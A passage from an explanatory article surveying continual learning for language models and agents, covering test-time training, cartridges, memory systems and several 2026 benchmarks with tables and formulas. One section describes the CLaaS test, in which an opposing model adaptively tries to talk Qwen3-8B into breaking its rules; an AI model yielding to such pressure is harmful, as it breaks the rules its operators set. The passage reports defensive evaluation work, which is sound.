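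Test-time training puts the update inside the act of reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes TTT-E2E, the method whose speed NVIDIA compared with that of ordinary attention. The model works through a long text in stretches:

1. It predicts each token of a stretch and compares its predictions with the actual text.
2. It takes a gradient step, W ← W − η∇ℓ(W), where ℓ is the prediction error and η is the step size.
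3. It reads the next stretch with the new weights.

Before release, an outer training process searches for starting weights that will work well after the model updates them on the text it reads, not just before. The model can then condense what it has read into its weights. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens of context, it kept the same advantage over full attention in predicting text, while other fast methods got worse as the context grew. But condensing a text loses some details, as the running total in linear attention also does.

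Test-time training usually updates a model's weights for a single input. In-place TTT, the version that *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests, resets its weights between inputs, so learning doesn't accumulate. SEAL's puzzle experiment also started from the same model for each self-edit. The tests of TTT-E2E measure how well it uses one long text, so they don't show that it improves from one session to the next. A developer could save the updated weights, but the next session would then start from weights fitted to the last one, and the risk of forgetting would return.

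Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO in this way on programming problems so hard that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving one within 64 attempts. They updated the weights after every failed attempt, and the model needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success. This shows that weight updates can help a model solve the hard problem it is working on, but not that they help it solve later problems.

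Cartridges keep the result of training but leave the original model alone. The method trains a small set of vectors to do the work of a long document, in effect a condensed key-value cache:

1. The model writes questions about the document. Some ask for a fact such as a date, and others combine the document with outside knowledge, as *Cartridges* (2025) sets out in its prompts.
2. A copy of the model with the whole document in its context answers the questions.
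3. Training adjusts the vectors until the frozen model gives similar answers with the vectors in place of the document.
4. Software loads the finished cartridge whenever the document is needed.

This is also self-distillation, but the lesson goes into a separate file. The file doesn't reset, so the magazine could make one from its style guide and use it for years. But adding another document means training another cartridge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests a sequential version in which each stage gets a new component on top of the original model, and performance did not improve steadily from stage to stage. A growing library of cartridges could still count as continual learning under the functional definition if it made the system better at its work. *ReasonCACHE* trains similar vectors to improve reasoning and reports results that match or beat those from changing the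 weights, so such files can hold some skills as well as facts.

*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, each of which condenses its own stream of information. This framework removes the sharp distinction between fixed weights and temporary context. In its "continuum memory system", some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. Over a million tokens, a block that updates every 1,000 tokens would change 1,000 times, and one that updates every 100,000 would change 10 times. The fast block could adapt to the current conversation while the slow one retained information that recurs across many conversations. This is similar to the range of timescales that Lampinen describes in the brain.

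Google's Hope model combines this memory with a component that learns how to modify itself. The paper reports that Hope improves continual learning and handles long contexts better, while remaining competitive as a general language model. It does not claim that Hope eliminates forgetting, which it describes as a natural result of compressing information into limited space. Hope's slower-updating blocks could accumulate experience across sessions, but only if the software saved them instead of reloading the released weights. The benchmark improvements also fall far short of showing that a deployed model can work and learn for months.

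### How long the methods have lasted

The table gives the largest models and longest series of updates in the experiments above, where the papers state them. Other researchers may have tested some of these methods on larger models or over longer series of updates, and developers routinely use LoRA on larger models for single tasks.

| Method | Largest model (weights) | Longest series | What remains afterwards |
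|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* | 3 billion for language, 7 billion for robots | One new task | Changed weights |
| SDFT | 14 billion on one task, 8 billion in a series | Three tasks | Changed weights |
| SDPO | 8 billion | Three tasks | Changed weights, or none kept for the next problem |
| LoRA and sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion in a series | 1,824 passages | An adapter, or changed memory slots |
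| SEAL | 7 billion | A series of passages, with gradual forgetting | Changed weights, except in the puzzle experiment |
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion | One long text | Nothing shown to carry over |
| Cartridges | 8 billion | Three tasks | A separate component for each |

If the magazine's assistant updated its weights once every working day, it would make about 125 updates in six months. Sparse memory fine-tuning has made well over that many updates, but only to teach facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights. SDFT has taught skills to larger models, but only three skills in sequence. Its largest test used a model with 14 billion weights, about 0.3% of Patel's rough figure for a leading model.

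## Do agents improve with experience when their weights stay fixed?

Saving a note takes far less computation than training a model, so researchers can test agents with fixed weights on realistic work, using the most capable models. But they still can't easily tell whether such an agent has learned anything. If the magazine's assistant edits transcripts better in June than in January, its notes may have helped, or the June transcripts may have been easier. If it did well from the start, it may never have needed the notes. The magazine could find out by comparing its work with that of an identical assistant with no memory, called a stateless baseline, on the same transcripts.

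Agents have kept notes on their own attempts since at least 2023, when *CLIN* described one that tried tasks such as boiling water in a simulated world. After each attempt, it updated its memory, which included a record of actions that had not helped. Researchers have since reported many gains from rewriting agents' prompts and memories. But Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most of these gains come from tuning an agent once against a fixed benchmark, which does not test the situation a deployed agent faces.

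### A database task with a stateless baseline

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around the stateless baseline. It has six tasks: fixing software, querying a database, estimating patients' survival, monitoring radio signals, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each task is a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that a model could not know from its training. A series of questions from existing benchmarks would not test learning, because a strong model could answer them well without it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

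In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The database has obscure names, such as a column called "vrf" for verified status, and it stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that works out the conventions early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

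The researchers run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a reset before every problem. The gain on a problem is the difference between the two rewards. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

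Suppose an agent needs 8 queries per question without experience and 2 with it. Its reward rises from 7/15, or 0.47, to 13/15, or 0.87. If the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is

(0.87 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.75

so experience gave it 75% of the possible improvement. A stronger model that needed only 2 queries from the start would earn the same reward with a gain of zero.

The gain can be misleading too. An agent that improves from 0.1 to 0.4 has a gain of 33%, but it still does worse than one that scores 0.47 every time. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report each system's reward relative to that of GPT-5.4 with no memory.

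### Plain context against memory systems

The simplest system they tested keeps the whole history in the context. The others carry experience forward in more selective ways:

- Notepad has the model rewrite a set of structured notes at every step.
- Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones.
- ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons, which it updates after each problem.
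- Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent from OpenAI, continue a single conversation and compact it as it grows.

The table shows the results for two of the five models, averaged over the six tasks.

| System | Model | Gain (%) | Reward above the reference (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
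| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 14.3 |

Every system improved somewhat with experience, so agents can learn without changing their weights. But the best system, which had no special memory, gained only about a quarter of what was possible. ACE gained a third as much as that system and cost twice as much.

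Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory. Their results support this clearly for Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad, but less clearly for GPT-5.4, where Mem0 gained as much as full context. The benchmark's website, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures for the same systems, with Mem0 ahead of full context on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%. A safer conclusion is that none of the memory systems clearly improved on keeping everything in context.

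Keeping the full history also works only while it fits in the context window. The benchmark's six sequences contain between 12 and 120 problems each, far less than the six months of work that would need about 12.5 million tokens. The benchmark therefore doesn't test memory systems on the long histories they are meant for.

The gains varied widely between tasks. With the best system, they were largest and appeared earliest in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the radio task, an agent sees 90 scans of a frequency band and must report which channels are in use, including those whose transmitters have temporarily gone silent. Keeping a list of every transmitter seen so far helps a lot, so the gain partly reflects record-keeping. To forecast sales, the agent must infer how each store's sales grow, which is closer to acquiring a skill.

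The same system learned almost nothing in poker, software repair or the patient studies. The poker opponent follows fixed rules, and a player could discover their weaknesses over 120 hands. Experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern in the patient studies was learnable, but the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations instead.

Agents often held on to incorrect early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. For example, if the migration in the database task changed electronics prices from cents to dollars, an agent that kept dividing by 100 would get every one of those prices wrong, and its notes would make the mistake more likely. Agents also made the opposite error, relying too heavily on the most recent problems. Both errors come from weighing evidence badly, which more storage would not fix. The models tested by Filbry and colleagues also weighed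 evidence badly when they had to answer without reasoning.

To see where the gains came from, Asawa and colleagues separated each system's gain on the first problem after a change from its gain on later problems. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most from one variant of a task to the next, but adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted quickly within a variant. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

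The 25.4% gain measures progress towards a maximum score that a person might not reach either, so it doesn't show how far these systems are from human learning. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

### Results from newer models

In late November 2026, the website still listed only the original twelve combinations of system and model, all using models older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with both of these, along with Kimi K3 and two older models. Each agent had 30 minutes for each of several short machine learning projects, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from project to project, while another started each project afresh.

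The main measure rewards agents for finding good solutions early. It takes the score of the best solution so far and averages it over the whole time limit:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score by time t) dt

Here B is the time limit, 30 minutes in this example, and the score counts as zero until the agent submits something valid. If an experienced agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 5 minutes and never improves on it, U is 0.8 × 25/30 = 0.67. A fresh agent that finds the same solution after 15 minutes gets 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. The experienced agent scores 27 points higher on a 100-point scale only because it found the solution sooner.

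The results roughly fit this pattern. Experience raised the measure for all five agents. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 gained about 21 points each, Opus 5 gained 7.5, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1, and GPT-5.4 gained 3.0. A quarter of the way through the time limit, experienced agents' best solutions were 24 points better on average. By the deadline, the difference was 1.2 points. Only two of the five agents still did better with experience, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse.

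Experience therefore mostly made the agents faster. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 submitted their first valid solution about nine minutes earlier when they had experience, and they may have saved some of that time by reusing code. An employer would value the speed, but it doesn't show that the agents had become better researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also averaged about 80 out of 100 without experience, which left them less room to improve their final results. Projects too difficult to finish in 30 minutes might show a more lasting benefit.

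Qin and colleagues also gave some agents relevant written insights from earlier projects, others a shuffled set of insights, and others none. Relevant insights changed where the agents began and how they searched, but did not consistently improve their final solutions. The researchers conclude that retaining knowledge and using it well are separate abilities.

Most of these comparisons were run only once. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison three times, the speed measure varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small, but it is larger than the average gain for either GPT model and almost as large as the gain for Opus 5. The results for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are more reliable.

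### What happens when the work changes

The editor's assistant might spend a month on transcripts, move to subtitles and then return to transcripts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, a study from Google DeepMind and the Mila institute in Quebec, tested agents under changes of this kind. They used one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and four streams of tasks:

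- Topic: questions about three databases, one after another.
- Workflow: software requests that leave out a necessary detail, then requests that are complete.
- Domain: science experiments in a text-based world, then complete software requests, then database questions.
- Compound: questions about two databases, then incomplete requests, then complete ones.

An agent practised on 50 tasks of one kind before moving to the next. Its only feedback was whether it had succeeded at each task, and the researchers did not tell it when the kind of task changed. After each block of 50, they tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the sequence, including kinds it had not yet encountered.

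They compared three methods that change progressively more of the harness. ReasoningBank stores a short lesson from each finished task and retrieves the one from the most similar past task. GEPA reviews a batch of attempts and rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every task. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent propose edits to the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the program that controls the agent. It keeps only the edits that improve results on a validation set from the current kind of work.

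For each kind of task, the study measures

plasticity = accuracy after its own block − starting accuracy

stability = −(interference + forgetting)

Interference is the average drop below starting accuracy on a kind of task before the agent has practised it. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on that kind of task between the end of its practice block and the end of the stream. For example, GEPA began the workflow stream with 53.8% accuracy on incomplete requests. Practice raised this by 15.5 points, which is its plasticity, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the block of complete requests, so its forgetting was 13 points.

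| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | −4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | −2.1 | 1.4 |

The numbers are percentage points, averaged over the four streams, and the agents' average accuracy at the start was 62%. All three methods left the agents slightly better overall. GEPA learned the most but also lost the most, and Chen and colleagues found that learning and stability were negatively related across streams and methods. Meta-Harness was an exception, as it learned less than ReasoningBank and was no more stable. GEPA still had the largest gain at the end, so an employer might well accept its instability.

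In the topic stream, the average change by the end was between −1.7 and +0.3 points. Forgetting explains only part of this, because the agents had gained little even right after practising on each database. This is discouraging for an assistant that moves between similar projects with different conventions, though small gains would be hard to detect with 50 test tasks per database. Claude Code did much better on the database task in Continual Learning Bench, gaining 43.6%, but there it could keep using what it had learned about a single database.

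### How notes overwrite and obstruct each other

GEPA puts the same strategy text in front of every task, so a rule for one kind of work affects all the others. In the compound stream, the database questions led GEPA to write instructions about exploring and checking data. These instructions lowered the agent's accuracy on incomplete software requests by 6.8 points before it had practised on any, because it looked things up when it should have asked the user for the missing detail. When the incomplete requests arrived, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034. By the end of the stream, an earlier gain of 4 points on one database had disappeared.

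The most severe losses came when two kinds of work looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In the workflow stream, practice with incomplete requests taught the GEPA agent to ask for missing details in 29.8% of test attempts, up from about 5%. The agent then practised on complete requests, where unnecessary questions were penalised, and afterwards asked in only 11.2% of attempts at incomplete requests. It had rewritten its general rule instead of learning which rule applied to which kind of request.

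ReasoningBank never overwrites a lesson, but it can retrieve the wrong one. It chooses lessons by comparing the wording of requests, and complete and incomplete requests are worded almost identically. By the end of the workflow stream, it retrieved a lesson from complete requests for 52% of incomplete ones, and its gain on incomplete requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5. The older lessons were still in the store, so better retrieval could in principle recover them, whereas a skill lost from a model's weights may not be recoverable.

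Training faces the same dilemma. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that external memory only moves the conflict between stability and plasticity into the memory, where entries compete for retrieval and prompt space. The remedies differ, however. Mixing old and new examples helps when training weights. But when Chen and colleagues mixed the four kinds of task in the compound stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because competing rules still had to share one prompt.

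Separating the notes by type of work seems more promising. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent over 12 rounds of code repair. The study held fixed the proposed skills, the decisions about which to accept, and the completed tasks, and changed only which tasks could retrieve a skill. That change determined whether the skill helped or harmed overall performance. The paper's method limits each skill to one family of tasks, which has the same strengths and drawbacks as keeping a separate LoRA adapter for each task.

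GEPA sometimes separated its notes without being told to. In the domain stream, it added new sections to its prompt, kept all six old sections on science experiments word for word, and showed no forgetting. Chen and colleagues call this behaviour fragile because GEPA condensed its database advice when the domain changed in the compound stream. They tested only one model, so a stronger one might separate its notes more reliably. *ContinualSkillBench*, another test of agents that write their own skills, reports that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining their skills than weaker ones.

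How much the tasks have in common also matters. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later. Memory systems differed clearly in how well they learned on the designed sequences. On the ordinary sequences and on held-out test tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. These results agree with Chen and colleagues about interference. They also support the decision by Asawa and colleagues to build each sequence around a shared structure, since unrelated tasks would make good and bad memory systems look much the same.

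Designed sequences can overstate how much memory will help in practice. Notes should help an assistant that edits only a magazine's transcripts, because the transcripts have a lot in common. An assistant that also handles contracts, travel and subtitles would face tasks more like those in ordinary sequences.

### Does Continual Learning Exam measure learning?

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to professional work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments for someone in a particular role. In one task, an engineer responsible for an older processor design reviews the available fixes, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests a fix, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers about known faults. Later assignments draw on earlier findings. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach count as failures.

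The researchers tested 17 combinations of harness and model, all with fixed weights. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. In a separate run, agents that failed a level were told the general area of the problem and could try once more. Opus 5 then passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across the 17 combinations, agents passed the first level in a median of 62.5% of tasks and the fifth in a median of 8.3%.

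That fall doesn't show that agents fail to learn, because ending a task at the first failure is enough to produce a steep decline. For example, an agent that learns nothing and has a 70% chance of passing any level it reaches would pass 39% of levels overall but complete all five in only 17% of tasks (0.7⁵).

The levels also get harder. The researchers checked this for each task, and the number of requirements grows with each level. In the processor task, it rises from 25 at the first level to 36 at the last, and a submission must meet every requirement for its level. An agent with a 99% chance of meeting each requirement independently would pass the first level 78% of the time and the last 70% of the time.

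The results for Opus 5 with feedback look different when each level counts only the tasks in which the agent reached it.

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

After the first level, the pass rate doesn't decline steadily, even though the work gets harder. The scores could be explained by Opus 5 learning enough from earlier assignments to offset the added difficulty, or by only the tasks that suited it reaching the later levels.

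The comparison between one attempt and two doesn't establish whether agents improve with experience either, because a second attempt would raise scores even if an agent remembered nothing afterwards. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. Both versions of Qwen3.8-Max passed more of the first three levels with feedback, but no more of the last two.

An agent's performance also depends on its harness. With the same six models and two attempts, agents passed an average of 28.2% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% with OpenClaw. Better memory could explain the gap, but so could better tools or instructions, which would help an agent on its first task as much as on its last.

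The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the harness before each task. The exam can also start an agent at any level, with the files from earlier levels already prepared. Researchers could then compare an agent that had worked up to the fourth level with a fresh copy given the same files. If the experienced agent did better, the difference would come from what it had learned during the work that wasn't in the files.

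## What do weight updates add to context?

An agent can learn from experience without changing its weights, but it might learn more if it also trained on that experience. To find out, researchers have to give one model the same tasks several times and vary only where it stores what it learns. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a test in which agents meet the same kinds of task again after gaps of varying length, notes that this comparison "exists only in pieces". Three studies from 2026 come closest to making it, and their results seem to conflict. In one, no method coped with every kind of change. In another, keeping past attempts in the context produced most of the improvement, and training added a little. In the third, training worked well and context had no effect.

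### Measuring transfer between two tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. GEPA and ACE change only the prompt's text. Supervised fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change all the weights. Cartridges trains a separate cache for each stage, and in-place TTT temporarily changes some weights for each input.

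The study scores all of them by backward and forward transfer. With only two tasks, the general formulas from the first section reduce to one subtraction each:

Backward transfer = R(2, 1) − R(1, 1)

Forward transfer = R(1, 2) − R(0, 2)

As before, R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after update i. Suppose a model learns to edit transcripts and then subtitles:

| | Transcripts (%) | Subtitles (%) |
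|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 40 | 30 |
| After learning transcripts | 70 | 36 |
| After learning subtitles | 62 | 75 |

Backward transfer is 62 − 70 = −8 points, because the model forgot some of what it had learned about transcripts, though it still finished 22 points above its starting score on them. Forward transfer is 36 − 30 = +6 points, because training on transcripts helped with subtitles before the model had trained on any subtitles. An update that did nothing would score zero on both measures, so interpreting them also requires the score on each task right after the model learned it, here 70% and 75%.

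### New domains and changed facts

In the test of new domains, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. Each stage had 500 training examples. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE was slightly steadier but showed the same pattern. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

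Part of GEPA's loss may be superficial, because each subject required its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could fail on finance for that reason alone. Keeping a separate prompt for each subject might have prevented much of the loss.

To find facts that had changed, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, they gave the model 500 changed facts, such as the name of a city's twin, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 stable ones. The score was the share of answers whose wording was close enough to the correct one. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, or three answers out of 50. SDFT learned few of the changes, and its score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO adapted best of the methods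 that change the weights. It gained 6.2 points in the second stage but averaged only 1.6 points above the untouched model.

Much of the damage to stable facts came from the test itself. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so the model had been training on edits that changed no facts. The researchers made a version of the test that kept only genuine updates and gave partial credit. In that version, SDFT no longer harmed the stable facts, but the model still didn't learn the changed ones with either SDFT or supervised fine-tuning. It learned a few with SDPO and GRPO, reaching about 0.22 by the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

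The evidence that training fails to overwrite outdated facts is therefore stronger than the evidence that learning new facts corrupts others. For SDFT, this failure may also be specific to the version used in this study, in which the teacher model still produced the old answers. In the original method, the teacher's context includes the new material, which could contain a correction, but Shenfeld and colleagues used it only to teach facts that did not replace earlier ones. Training in this study was also brief, at about 16 weight updates per stage.

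### Gradual drift and agent tasks

The test of gradual drift used the annual reports that American companies file with regulators. The model had to predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall in the 30 days after each filing. It learned from about 500 filings a year, in order from 2015 to 2020, and the researchers tested it on both earlier and later years. Before learning from these filings, the model did no better than guessing.

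SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years, while its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. GRPO got worse on both, probably because share prices are a noisy reward and it reinforced lucky guesses. GEPA wrote generic advice about financial analysis, which did not help with future years. ACE fitted past years better but also failed on future years.

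These differences are small given how little data there is. Near the end of the series, only one future year with 50 filings was left to test, so 62% means about six more correct answers than guessing would give. A model that always gives the same answer can also beat 50% in a year when most shares move the same way. GRPO collapsed into giving the same answer every time at a higher learning rate, so the researchers had to lower it.

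The agent test used chains of steps in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, ACE raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and supervised fine-tuning raised that of the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40.0%. The smaller model was trained on more than a thousand successful runs by the larger one, whereas ACE drew its lessons from the agent's own runs. Both approaches can work, but these results don't show which works better because the models and the sources of the runs differed.

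The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods are not enough for most kinds of change. But they tested only prompts that a method had rewritten or condensed, and did not test the simplest use of context, showing the model its own past attempts.

### Past attempts in context, with and without training

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments: 22 bugs in one code repository, 21 jobs in a set of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. The tasks in each environment had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next.

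For each task, the procedure was as follows:

1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts, and the researchers record its success rate.
2. The environment returns a result for each attempt, such as how many tests passed.
3. The agent adds attempts to its context, trains a LoRA adapter on them, or does both.
4. It makes another round of 16 attempts, or two more with SDPO, and learns from those too. These don't count towards its score.
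5. It moves to the next task with whatever it has retained.

Each score therefore reflects only what the agent learned from earlier tasks. The context could hold about 76,000 tokens of past attempts. The table gives results for the best way of filling it, which was to keep one successful attempt per task until the space ran out.

| Method | Code (%) | Apps (%) | Laboratory (%) | Database (%) | Average (%) |
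|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone added 20.6 points to the average and GRPO alone added 8.2. The two gains overlap, since GRPO added only 2.2 points for an agent that could already read its past attempts. SDPO lowered the average both with and without context.

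The extra 2.2 points are uncertain. The researchers ran every method on five random task orders. Adding GRPO raised the average in four and lowered it slightly in the other, but one order, with a gain of 6.7 points, accounts for more than half of the total gain.

GRPO training helped most consistently when the agent's context kept the best attempt from each round, even if that attempt had failed. With this method, training improved results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order, and the average rose from 43.5% to 49.8%. But an agent that kept only its successes reached 49.4% without any training, so in this case weight updates helped about as much as choosing better examples.

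### The checks that agents skipped

Records of the attempts show that agents looked things up much less when they had past attempts in context. In the simulated apps, for example, they almost stopped consulting the documentation, because the past attempts already showed how to use each app. They also finished more of their tasks within the turn limit.

Knowing how a database is organised saves an agent from exploring it again, but doesn't show that a new query is correct. Yet as the series went on, agents with past attempts in context increasingly submitted answers without running a single query first. They solved more database and coding tasks than agents without those attempts in context, but they also submitted more wrong answers.

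Adding GRPO restored some of this checking while keeping lookups low. In one task, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people and request the other three shares. In a typical failure, the agent with context alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted immediately. The agent with context and GRPO calculated 119/4 = $29.75 and read back its requests before submitting. It passed all 16 attempts, compared with 10 of 16 for context alone, and inspected the final result in 44% of attempts, compared with 6%.

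GRPO rewards an attempt for its result, so it can discourage a habit that the context encourages but that leads to failure. The SDPO teacher, by contrast, reads a successful attempt in its own context and may learn the same shortcuts from it. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and note that they haven't shown that the checks caused the improvement. In another database task, every agent failed all 16 attempts, whether or not it had queried first, because the grader required the rows in an order that wasn't in the instructions.

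What the agents learned was split between their weights and their context. The researchers took trained agents that had used both context and GRPO, and removed either the stored attempts or the weight updates. On coding tasks the agents had already seen, one such agent solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only its new weights and 23.6% with only its stored attempts. In the apps, agents with only the new weights did worse than the original model, while those with only the stored attempts kept most of the benefit. Training had adapted the app agents' weights to work with the context, and they were of little use without it.

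The comparison between GRPO and SDPO is unequal, because GRPO made eight weight updates per task from 32 attempts, while SDPO made three from 48. SDPO's poor result may therefore be due more to this setup than to self-distillation in general, especially since the same method produced the best result in the third study.

### A task where context did not help

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a model while people are using it, and tests it on following instructions under pressure. The model, Qwen3-8B, has to obey several rules at once while another model tries to talk it into breaking one. The other model adjusts its approach as it learns what works, and a program checks every reply from Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B goes through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20 and, unlike the agents in the previous study, sees each one only once.

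The system stores recent attempts and trains on them repeatedly to learn more from each scenario. The table gives the percentage of successful defences, averaged over nine runs. PPO and REINFORCE++ are standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Method | Groups not yet met (%) | All groups at the end (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | 27.2 | |
| Feedback in context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
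| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

The results for new groups are a better test of general learning than the final score, which includes scenarios the model had trained on. On new groups, SDPO still more than doubled the success rate, while context left it almost unchanged. SDPO relied heavily on reusing old attempts, and its final score fell from 75.2% to 45.3% when the system discarded each attempt after one update instead of after 50. REINFORCE++ could not reuse attempts as much, and it collapsed when the system kept them for 50 updates.

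The context in this test was weaker than it could have been. It held earlier messages from the opposing model, with the outcome and some feedback, but not the tested model's own replies, so the tested model never saw an example of a good answer. It was also limited to 20,000 tokens, about a quarter of what Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed. They found that showing an agent only its successes worked better than including its failures, and a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time would mostly have read about failures.

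### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost everything except the size of the model.

| Study | Tasks | Source of the lessons | What went into the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Unrelated subjects, changing facts, noisy trends, chains of web actions | Mostly prepared sets of correct answers | Rewritten prompts and playbooks |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Related tasks in one environment | The agent's own attempts, 32 or 48 per task | Complete past attempts |
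| Fallah and colleagues | One skill against an opponent that adapts | The model's own attempts, one scenario at a time | Feedback on past attempts |

The most important difference is probably what the model lacked. An agent that is new to a database lacks information that a past attempt supplies. In the instruction-following task, the rules were already in the prompt and the model failed to follow them, so adding more text was unlikely to help. Similarly, the editor's assistant can learn the rule about hesitations from a note, but may need training to develop a habit of rereading the transcript before handing it in.

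*WHALE* (2026), which alternates between improving a model's harness and its weights, found a similar split. On mathematics, changing the harness gave only 0.42% accuracy, while updating the weights gave 15.42%. On questions that required a search engine, changing the harness raised the share of searches that found the right material from 26.88% to 60.61%, and took far fewer attempts than training. The paper suggests trying a short search for harness improvements before training, since this is a quick way to find out whether the harness or the weights are limiting the system.

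Past attempts are most useful when the next task resembles them, as in the environments that Mirtaheri and colleagues chose. When they moved an agent's stored attempts to a different environment, the attempts helped with coding but made the agent worse in the apps. Task order alone can also matter. In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when they came in random order, with the same memory method. Holding back new experiences until five of the same kind had accumulated recovered almost half of the loss. GEPA's collapse between finance and biology is a more extreme case, because a single prompt had to work for unrelated subjects.

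The form of the context may explain why prompts did badly in one study and past attempts did well in another. Asawa and colleagues found that plain history generally matched or beat dedicated memory systems. A complete attempt preserves details that a summary would omit, and adding a new attempt doesn't change the old ones. But complete attempts take far more space than summaries, and in the code repository the context was full after about four tasks.

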